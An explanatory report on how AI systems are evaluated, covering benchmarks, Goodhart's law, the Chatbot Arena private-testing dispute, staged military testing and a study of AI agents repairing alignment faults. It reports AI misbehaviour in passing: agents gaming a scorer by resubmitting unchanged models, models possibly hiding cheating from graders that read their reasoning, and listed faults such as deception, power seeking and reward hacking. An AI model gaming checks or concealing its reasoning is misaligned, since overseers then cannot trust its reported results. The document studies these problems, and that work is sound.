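# Who evaluates AI systems and why: developers, third-party evaluators, the public and standards

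## What is an AI evaluation, and who uses the results?

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that answers a stated question. The question may be narrow, such as whether a chatbot quotes the right refund policy, or broad, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society "to inform decisions about their use". Manheim likewise argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information is, in a formal sense, worthless if it changes nobody's actions.

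A benchmark is narrower than an evaluation. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as two hundred exam questions with an answer key, and people use it to compare systems. Every system gets the same tasks under the same conditions, so a difference in score should reflect a difference between the systems. An evaluation may use one benchmark, several or none, since it can also rely on experts attacking the system or on trials with human users.

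People use the term "evaluation" in different ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a body of nine countries and the European Union, applies it to a single set of tasks and notes that others call this a benchmark. Burden and colleagues found a more troublesome inconsistency in the phrase "capability evaluation". Developers and regulators use it for testing whether a system is safe to release, while firms that adopt AI use it for testing whether a system can take over a particular job in their organisation.

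### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as whether a model can find the flaw in a program. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether an agent told to fix that flaw also opens private files it doesn't need. Safeguard tests measure whether protections work, such as whether a user who wants a working attack can get past the filters by rewording the request.

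A system can be capable of doing a task well and still fail because of its propensities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it makes poor allocations despite having the skill to avoid them. They also show why capability and propensity need different mathematical models. A standard model from psychological testing puts the chance of success on a task at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply failure gives way to success, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. When θ is a propensity instead, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the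 result so that success peaks between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

They illustrate this with a system that prefers red and must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong preference. In experiments on six families of language models, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The traits were mild (colour preference, risk aversion, sociability, readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge) and the questions were deliberately easy multiple choice, so the result supports the method more than any claim about dangerous tendencies.

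A successful attack on a system's safeguards proves that a weakness exists, but Burden and colleagues point out that failing to find flaws does not show that the system is safe. In capability tests, a model that refuses a task scores zero, just like one that cannot do it, so the International Network tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off.

### What exactly is under test

An AI model is the trained component, and an AI system is the product built around it, including its documents, filters, tools and permissions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses factual errors to illustrate the difference. A model on its own may invent a historical event, a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous version may pay out the wrong refund. A good score for the model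 therefore does not establish that the product works. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, members of the International Network agree that systems need evaluation too, but best practice for evaluating them is not yet settled.

The software that runs a test is called the harness, and even a test of a bare model needs one. It includes the model's tools, memory and limits during the test. A model that fails to repair a program when it can only write text may succeed once the harness lets it run the program and read the error message. Elicitation means prompting, equipping or tuning the model so that the test shows what it can do. For example, an evaluator might reword an ambiguous instruction or allow the model more computation for reasoning. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. If the evaluator overdoes elicitation and fits the prompts to the particular tasks in the test,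 the model looks more capable than it is.

A score may not mean what it seems to mean. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it claims to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on security terms has low construct validity as a test of hacking, since a model could know the vocabulary and still be unable to break into a server. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, also spoils a test, because the model may simply reproduce solutions that were posted online before training. Evaluators usually guard against this with a held-out test, which they keep from the people who build or tune the system. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme of this kind, in which developers volunteer models for testing on "blind" data inside a closed environment (NIST, 2026).

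### Who runs tests and who reads them

Developers, the organisations that build models, run the first tests on them. Everyone else who tests is a third-party evaluator. Governments have set up some of these, including UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* page lists the two institutes' joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The other third-party evaluators are non-profits such as METR, commercial auditors and university groups.

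An evaluator can be outside the developer and still not be independent. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) ties independence to who chooses the systems to evaluate, who chooses the questions, and who decides whether to publish the findings. A third-party auditor has little independence if the developer pays it and its contract forbids publication.

The readers of evaluation results are a larger and more varied group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps six kinds of actor and the channels that carry results between them.

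| Actor | What it sees | What it does with results |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers (developers) | Their own user data, internal tests and sales; public scores, rivals' performance, press and policy | Release models, adjust training |
| Evaluation providers | Results of the tests they run | Design benchmarks, publish scores, retire old tests |
| Consumers, both people and organisations | Leaderboards, news, their own experience | Choose which system to adopt |
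| Regulators | Leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports, press | Require tests or disclosure, issue voluntary frameworks |
| Funders | Scores, market adoption, press sentiment, past incidents | Direct capital |
| Media | Scores, market shifts, incidents, regulatory action | Choose what to cover, and so what others notice |

The groups that use evaluation results also influence one another. Funders give money to developers whose models score well, which gives developers more reason to train for high scores. Consumers rely on scores because they cannot inspect a model's abilities for themselves, and their choices determine developers' revenue.

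Dave and colleagues drew the map as a simplified frame for a computer simulation. Its regulators only read results, whereas real governments also run tests and buy AI systems. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a US government purchasing agency, to support evaluation during federal procurement. The map's "consumers" include both individuals, such as a teenager doing homework, and organisations, such as a bank. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* distinguishes between users within organisations, listing business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among those who use evaluation reports.

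Burden and colleagues identify three motives for testing AI systems. Comparison means choosing between systems or tracking progress across generations. Understanding means finding out why a system behaves as it does. Assurance means establishing the conditions under which a system works reliably, or a limit on how badly it can behave. In their survey, 57% of papers belonged to the benchmarking tradition, which serves comparison, while the two traditions most concerned with assurance accounted for about 10% and 8%. They warn that their selection may overstate benchmarking's share, but the imbalance is still notable because decisions about release and regulation mainly require assurance.

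### One score, five readers

Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 software-security tasks. Each is a small program with a hidden flaw that the model must find and exploit. The model solves 130, or 65%.

The 65% score is uncertain. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), about 3.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 72%. A rival model that solved 138 tasks would not be clearly better on those totals alone, though a task-by-task comparison might show whether it is. NIST used more refined methods in its report AI 800-3, which analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks with statistical models that also estimate how hard each item is, something an average score does not show.

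The developer's engineer cares least about the total. She wants to understand the 70 failures, and for that she needs the logs. Perhaps the model misread the instructions, or ran out of time, or a bug in the harness threw away correct answers. Perhaps in 20 cases it refused on safety grounds. Each cause calls for a different repair, and the previous version's results on the same tasks would tell her whether the last repair worked. (Once she has tuned the model on these tasks, they are no longer a clean measure of it.)

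The release committee must decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Several developers have tied such decisions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or withhold release. The committee needs to know how 65% compares with the threshold, and Bogen recommends that evaluators define the level of concern before running the test. The committee also needs to know the most the model could do for a determined user. The model may be able to solve some or all of the 20 tasks it refused, so its score without safeguards could be as high as 150 out of 200, or 75%. The number of attempts also matters. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each independent try will solve it at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time, so a model that solves 130 tasks on the first attempt is very different from one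 that solves 130 within ten attempts. Because the score measures only capability, the committee needs separate results on safeguards and propensity.

A government institute wants to know whether the model is dangerous to the public and has no particular reason to take the developer's word. It would ask for the exact model version, the harness and the settings, access with the safeguards switched off, and evidence that none of the tasks had leaked into the training data. Better still, it would run its own tasks, which the developer has never seen. It also has to judge how well the tasks represent real attacks, because results on 200 small programs may be weak evidence of the ability to attack a defended network, where an intruder must carry out many steps in sequence without being noticed.

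A company thinking of buying the model to check its own code needs to know whether it beats the alternatives at that job. The company's programs may be larger, older and in a different language than those in the benchmark. A benchmark that counts only successes also leaves out false alarms, and a tool that finds 130 real flaws along with 5,000 imaginary ones would overwhelm the staff who have to check them. The company needs to know the cost and time per task, and then to run a trial on its own code with its own filters and permissions in place. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests setting the pass mark for such a trial by naming the failures that are unacceptable however good the average is, and comparing the rest with the previous system, human performance or similar products.

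A newspaper reader who sees "AI cracks 65% of security tests" wants to know whether to worry. Manheim observes that nobody can tell from the number alone whether even 90% is excellent or merely good. The reader needs to know what a task involves, who set and ran the test, and what last year's models scored. A comparison with humans would help if the article says which humans, because matching undergraduates who had an hour is different from matching professionals who had a week.

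### Four purposes

Other sources classify the purposes of evaluation differently. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, lists improving an organisation's internal processes, assuring outsiders and validating claims. Bogen's four goals are to inform, evaluate, communicate and change behaviour. The five readers above suggest a simpler division into three purposes. The committee, the institute and the buyer all measure present capability and risk, though for different decisions. The engineer uses evaluation to guide improvement, and the newspaper reader depends on it to inform the public.

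The fourth purpose, building common practice, becomes relevant only when a second developer runs the same 200 tasks. If one firm allows a single attempt and the other allows ten, or if one counts refusals as failures and the other excludes them, buyers and regulators cannot compare their scores. Evaluators make the next evaluation easier to run and interpret when they make these choices publicly and, as the International Network advises, decide the purpose of a test before choosing its tasks.

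## Can one test both measure a system and help to improve it?

In the example of the 200 security tasks, an engineer used the results to repair the model and a release committee used them to judge it. In 1967, the philosopher Michael Scriven named the first use formative evaluation, which guides work in progress, and the second summative evaluation, which judges the result. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats an analogy from Scriven's colleague Bob Stake, who compared formative evaluation to the cook tasting the soup and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it.

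Scriven drew the distinction between formative and summative evaluation in an argument with Lee Cronbach, who held that evaluation does more good while a school course can still be changed than once it is on the market. Scriven thought the final verdict mattered just as much. He also denied that formative evaluation could be less rigorous, since an inaccurate result midway sends the project in the wrong direction. He listed several levels of formative evaluation, from an author's own revisions to a full study by external experts. An outsider's test can therefore be formative, and a developer's own test is summative when the developer uses it to decide whether to release a system.

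Clinton and Hattie object to the phrases "formative test" and "summative test", which they trace to a 1971 handbook by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his co-authors. They argue that any test can serve either purpose and that only the interpretation differs. That is right when a test is run once, but it is harder to maintain when a developer runs the same test fifty times, because each repair to the system depends on what that particular test happened to show.

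### Why improvement needs measurement

Suppose the engineer changes the model and it now solves 136 of the 200 tasks, up from 130. If the engineer had tested the two versions on separate random sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 percentage points, so a 3-point gain could easily be luck.

Comparing the versions task by task helps. Say the new version solves 10 tasks that the old one failed and fails 4 that the old one solved. The standard error of the gain drops to about 1.9 points. If the new version had instead gained 46 tasks and lost 40, the net gain would be the same but the standard error would be about 4.6 points. Even the 10–4 split is not conclusive, since 14 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. But the engineer now knows which four tasks her repair may have broken, which she couldn't learn from the total score.

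Without measuring the system, a developer would keep useless changes and miss harmful ones. But repeated use of the same test causes a problem, because developers test and fix a system many times before a release, and each round fits it a little more closely to the test.

### Goodhart's law and the best of ten

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. A test used as a target may lose a little of its value or nearly all of it, depending on how the developer uses it, so the popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is an overstatement.

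The mildest damage comes from using a test to choose the best of many versions. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 70%, and gives each a test of 400 tasks. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 3.5 points, above the true rate. The developer would then report about 73.5% for a model whose true rate is 70%, even though nobody cheated or trained on the test. Retesting the chosen version on 400 new tasks brings its expected score back to 70%.

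| Equally good versions tried | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% |
| 10 | 73.5% |
| 27 | 74.6% |
| 100 | 75.7% |

The excess from choosing the best-scoring version grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with a longer test. With 1,600 tasks, the best of ten would be expected to score about 71.8%. The size of the excess also depends on the assumption that the versions' errors are independent. If all ten versions take the same tasks, an easy batch raises all their scores without separating them. When half of the variance in the errors is shared, the excess falls from 3.5 points to about 2.5.

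Real versions are rarely equally good, so choosing the top scorer tends to pick a better one. If the true rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the same as the measurement error, the top scorer of ten will score about 75% on average. Its true rate will average about 72.5%, so half of its lead over the average version is real. The developer is right to pick it, but advertising the 75% would overstate its true rate.

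### The Leaderboard Illusion

This distinction between a better model and a score raised by luck is central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which sports statisticians also use. It gives the probability that model i beats model j as π_i / (π_i + π_j), where π is a model's strength. A model with a 100-point lead on the site's scale wins about 64% of the time.

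*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that developers could test several unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish a score only for the one they released. In the first three months of 2025, it identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, whose variants appeared just before it released Llama 4. Meta had 43 if Arena's separate leaderboard for images is included. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public in second place.

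To see what a developer could gain from such testing, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

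LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so a gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but noise still inflates the published score when a developer publishes only the higher one. The intervals extended about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants measured with that precision would be expected to score about 20 points too high.

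LMArena put the effect much lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Most of the difference comes from the number of votes. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so 11 points at 3,000 votes corresponds to about 19 at 1,000. The size of the simulated gain is also disputed. Singh and colleagues report it inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that the simulation merely drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width, but the paper describes simulated contests scored with Bradley–Terry. The two sides may have been discussing different drafts. Either way, the real experiment and the arithmetic are better guides than the simulation.

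The note's more interesting objection is that the critics confused real differences between variants with luck in their scores. The operator considers helping a developer find its best variant part of a benchmark's job, and argues that the luck disappears as new visitors vote. Whether it does depends on how the site counts votes. If the site adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 earlier ones, three-fifths of the boost from luck remains, while a score based only on the new votes would have none of it.

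LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about whether private testing is fair. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows and that it published this policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could run them. Even if every developer knew, a small laboratory with only one variant couldn't pick the best of 27 variants.

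The operator has since changed some of its rules. By September 2025, LMArena's leaderboard policy (2025) labeled the score of a model tested before release "preliminary" until enough fresh votes had come in. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), keeps that label and still lets developers test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public cap on the number of variants, for instance three at a time. Fresh votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but readers of the leaderboard still can't see how many variants the developer tested.

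### Training towards the test

Training a model towards a test changes the model, whereas using the test to choose among finished versions does not. After such training, a fresh sample of similar questions may not reveal that anything is wrong.

Singh and colleagues tried this with a small language model. They trained three copies for the same number of steps and varied only the share of training examples that came from Arena contests. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. They also gave each copy MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

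| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed flat or declined. The model did get better at giving the answers the judge prefers to the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write, but the higher score was not a sign of broader ability.

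LMArena objected that ArenaHard isn't Arena. ArenaHard's prompts are fixed, and a language model judges the answers instead of a human. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But Goodhart's law applies to ArenaHard too, and a correlation measured across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on material that resembles ArenaHard. The experiment shows how much a model's score can rise without a matching rise elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

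A developer can also fit a model to a test's style. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta's entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, was a model customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the statement. Arena promised to add the publicly downloadable version, since people choosing that model needed a score for the one they could actually get. (Its 2026 rules require a developer that wants a score shown before release to confirm in writing that the tested model and the released one are identical.)

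Whether such tuning is a fault depends on what the score is for. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators told critics that if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That is a fair answer for the developer of a general chatbot, since training towards a good sample of its users' requests improves the product, but a poor one for a bank that wants accurate summaries of contracts. Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a released sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

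When a test's own questions get into a model's training data, they damage the test more directly. OpenAI gave this contamination as one of its reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, in February 2026.

### Repairing the symptom

A developer can also weaken a test by fixing only the specific failures it revealed, rather than their cause. For example, a tester asks a customer-service chatbot 100 questions, and it invents refund policies in 20 of its answers. The developer writes a correct answer to each of those 20 questions and adds these answers to the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot now scores 100 on the same questions.

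Perhaps the chatbot guesses whenever the company's documents don't cover a question. If so, it still does, and a hundred new questions about other gaps in the documents would again produce about 20 invented answers, but the first test can no longer detect the fault. A better repair would teach the chatbot to recognise when it has no source and pass the customer to a member of staff.

The tester can tell the two repairs apart by writing new questions that share the suspected cause but not the wording. If the chatbot invented a policy on damaged shoes, she can ask about a late delivery or a cancelled subscription that the documents also don't cover. She should include questions that the documents do answer, because a chatbot could also stop inventing policies by passing every customer to staff.

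The same problem is more serious for propensity tests. If a developer finds that a coding agent opens private files and trains it not to, the agent may learn to respect privacy, or it may learn only to avoid folders that look like the ones in the test. Either way, it will pass when the developer repeats the test.

### Held-out tests and moving questions

The standard remedy is a held-out test. In the best-of-ten example, the developer would choose a version using one set of 400 tasks and report its score on another. The second set works only while it has no influence on the choice. If the developer dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same held-out tasks, it has started selecting on those too. A held-out test becomes less reliable as developers reuse it, and seeing the scores can be enough to cause this, even if they never see the questions.

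Good questions therefore get used up, and evaluators are tempted to retire old ones and bring in new ones. Arena comes close to doing this automatically, since visitors write new prompts every day. Yet Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer that has many of last month's prompts can therefore predict some of next month's. Large developers collect more prompts because their models appear in more contests, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data.

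Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%, so a model that left the leaderboard early earned its score on a different mixture of questions from one that arrived late. Singh and colleagues illustrated the effect with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. They simulated 2,000 contests in which the second kind gradually came to dominate. When D dropped out halfway, the final ranking of the four differed from the ranking when all of them stayed to the end.

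Arena does drop models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and says that it reweights contests so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for how often a model appeared, but not for the lack of answers to questions it never received. To link an old test to a new one, an evaluator has to run some of the old models on the new questions or include a few of the same questions in both tests. Those shared questions are then the most exposed to leaks.

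Another remedy is to keep some evidence out of training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs that a model is cheating or has misunderstood its task. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. If the grader could see the reasoning and marked down suspicious passages, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop writing about it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the written reasoning during reinforcement learning. This gives up one way of improving the model so that evaluators can still use the reasoning as evidence. The protection is only partial, because rewarding good answers still shapes the reasoning that leads to them. Outsiders also have only the company's word that it follows this practice.

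### Private tests can mislead too

Secrecy also has drawbacks, as the simulation by Dave and colleagues shows. They built an artificial market with six developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks, and ran it for 40 simulated months. Each developer's model has a level of ability on six dimensions: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to act with tools. A benchmark gives each dimension a weight, and a model's score is roughly the weighted sum of its abilities. Consumers weight the same abilities according to their own needs, and this weighting determines how satisfied they are with a model. Dave and colleagues study the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble what it tests.

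Dave and colleagues then compared a market in which all benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. They did 10 runs per condition with language models making the strategic decisions and 50 per condition with fixed rules. With language models, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine and widened it on four.

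The widening occurs because making a test private in the simulation mainly means changing its weights somewhat, to represent how hidden questions differ from published ones. For example, if a clinical test gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, a model that rates 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning scores 60.5. If the private version gives knowledge 55% and reasoning 45%, the same model scores 63.5, although it has become no better at helping doctors. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, the consistent pattern disappeared.

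In the rule-based runs, the changed weights alone accounted for 93–96% of the movement in the gap, and changes in what developers chose to work on accounted for very little. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about Goodhart's law, including whether secrecy makes developers less inclined to chase scores, which is the usual argument for secrecy. The result also depends on the authors' choices. With a different set of opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal tests never widened the gap in the rule-based runs, and four of the 13 results changed direction when the authors counted only the consumers who care most about safety. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not claim to have shown an effect in real markets.

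Hiding a test keeps systems from learning its questions, but it doesn't ensure that the test measures the right thing. It can even make a poor test harder to detect, since outsiders can't inspect the questions. An evaluator can reduce that risk by describing publicly what the private questions cover, publishing a few retired examples, and checking that scores on the test agree with how well systems do the actual job.

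### How the US Air Force separates the two

Engineers outside AI have long dealt with the conflict by testing in separate stages. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes two traditional ones. Developmental testing helps engineers design an aircraft and checks its parts and their integration against technical specifications. Operational testing then checks whether representative crews can carry out a mission with it under conditions as close as possible to combat. Developmental testing is largely formative and operational testing largely summative, though an aircraft that fails a specification in developmental testing also can't move on.

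Developmental and operational testing traditionally did not overlap. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to its designers, and one that passed moved on to operational testing. If it failed there, it returned to developmental testing. Operational testing changed the conditions as well as the tasks and included independent evaluation, which protected the verdict in ways that a second set of exam questions would not.

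The National Academies concluded that this clear division, which had served most weapon systems well for about 70 years, fails for AI. A deployed model will meet conditions that its training data did not contain, so its developers have to monitor, retrain and retest it for as long as it is in use, and there is never a final version to evaluate. Their report calls for testing throughout the system's life, under both the old conditions and newly observed ones.

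Under continuous testing, development and testing no longer happen at separate times, but the Air Force can still keep test data separate from training data. Suppose an image-recognition model mistakes snow-covered trucks for buildings during an exercise. Those images are especially useful for training, but once the developers have used them, testers can no longer use them to measure how well the model recognizes trucks in snow. The testers need images of other trucks in other snowy scenes, which they have kept from the developers.

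## How do developers use evaluation while building and releasing a model?

A company that builds a language model tests it from the first weeks of training until customers stop using it. The table shows this testing for the imaginary model from the example of the 200 security tasks. Companies divide the work differently, so the last column gives one plausible arrangement.

| Stage | Question | Test | Decision | Who decides |
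|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Is the model still improving? | The same short benchmarks, run on each saved copy | Continue, change or stop the training | Research lead |
| After training | What does it get wrong, and why? | Behaviour tests, logs, long conversations with experts | Which faults to repair, and how | Engineers who tune the model |
| Capability thresholds | Could it do serious harm without safeguards? | Dangerous tasks with safeguards off | Which protections it needs | Senior safety staff |
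| Safeguards | Do the protections hold? | Attacks by staff, outsiders and other models | Strengthen the protections or accept them | Senior safety staff |
| Release | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | All earlier results and a small trial with users | Release, restrict, delay or cancel | Release committee and executives |
| Use | Does it behave as the tests predicted? | Monitoring, complaints, incident reports | Repair, restrict or withdraw | Product and safety staff |

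The earliest tests, which have to be quick, check whether training is still working. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and run the same benchmarks on each one. If the coding score falls at three checkpoints in a row, the research lead can stop training and look for the cause before spending the rest of the budget.

Post-training then turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's engineers first train the model on good answers from humans or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. They test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one candidate for release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if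 an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the period before a release as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again.

### Handing the cycle to AI agents

Researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley have tried to automate this cycle. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in small open-weight models.

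| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately knows to be false |
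| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result where the other four could build on it. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before each run.

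Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed, (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). A model that rises from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of its gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which stays low if a method works on only some of the benchmarks. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. If any share is zero or negative, the overall score is zero. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

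Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of academic knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check was lenient, because a method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. If each interval extended five points either way, a model could lose almost ten points and still pass. The paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, while Anthropic's summary says they worked "without degrading capabilities". The copy on Anthropic's website also omits "largely" from its abstract and has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

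The final tests were only partly held out. For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and in all ten cases the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on it. But to choose a method for further testing, they took the leading few and picked the one that scored best on that same hidden benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark part of the selection, and rely instead on Petri, which they had not used to select methods. Petri is an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the original model on Petri for almost every fault and conversation length. When the agents trained against one benchmark instead of several, the repair did not generalise.

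The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. With up to eight hours each, they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea and scored it the same way. The best automated method outscored the human ideas on all seven faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

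The agents could revise a method after seeing its score and the humans could not, so neither the paper nor Anthropic calls this a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so part of it is luck, as with the best of ten versions in the earlier example. Anthropic's chart for deception makes the margin look wider than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic writes that the best automated method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean that the best human proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

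A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its written reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their results.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This near-tie is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment, because this time Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, and the 65% came from the best of more than 50 methods.

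All of this depends on having a test for the fault. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes important tasks that are vaguely defined and hard to check. Automated work on those tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and the developer would then be confident in wrong results. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, and they say their method could fail on unknown or rare faults.

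### Capability first, then safeguards

Large developers have written frameworks that specify what to test for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what to do about the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, has published four reports on how its member companies apply these frameworks. The Forum describes a two-stage process.

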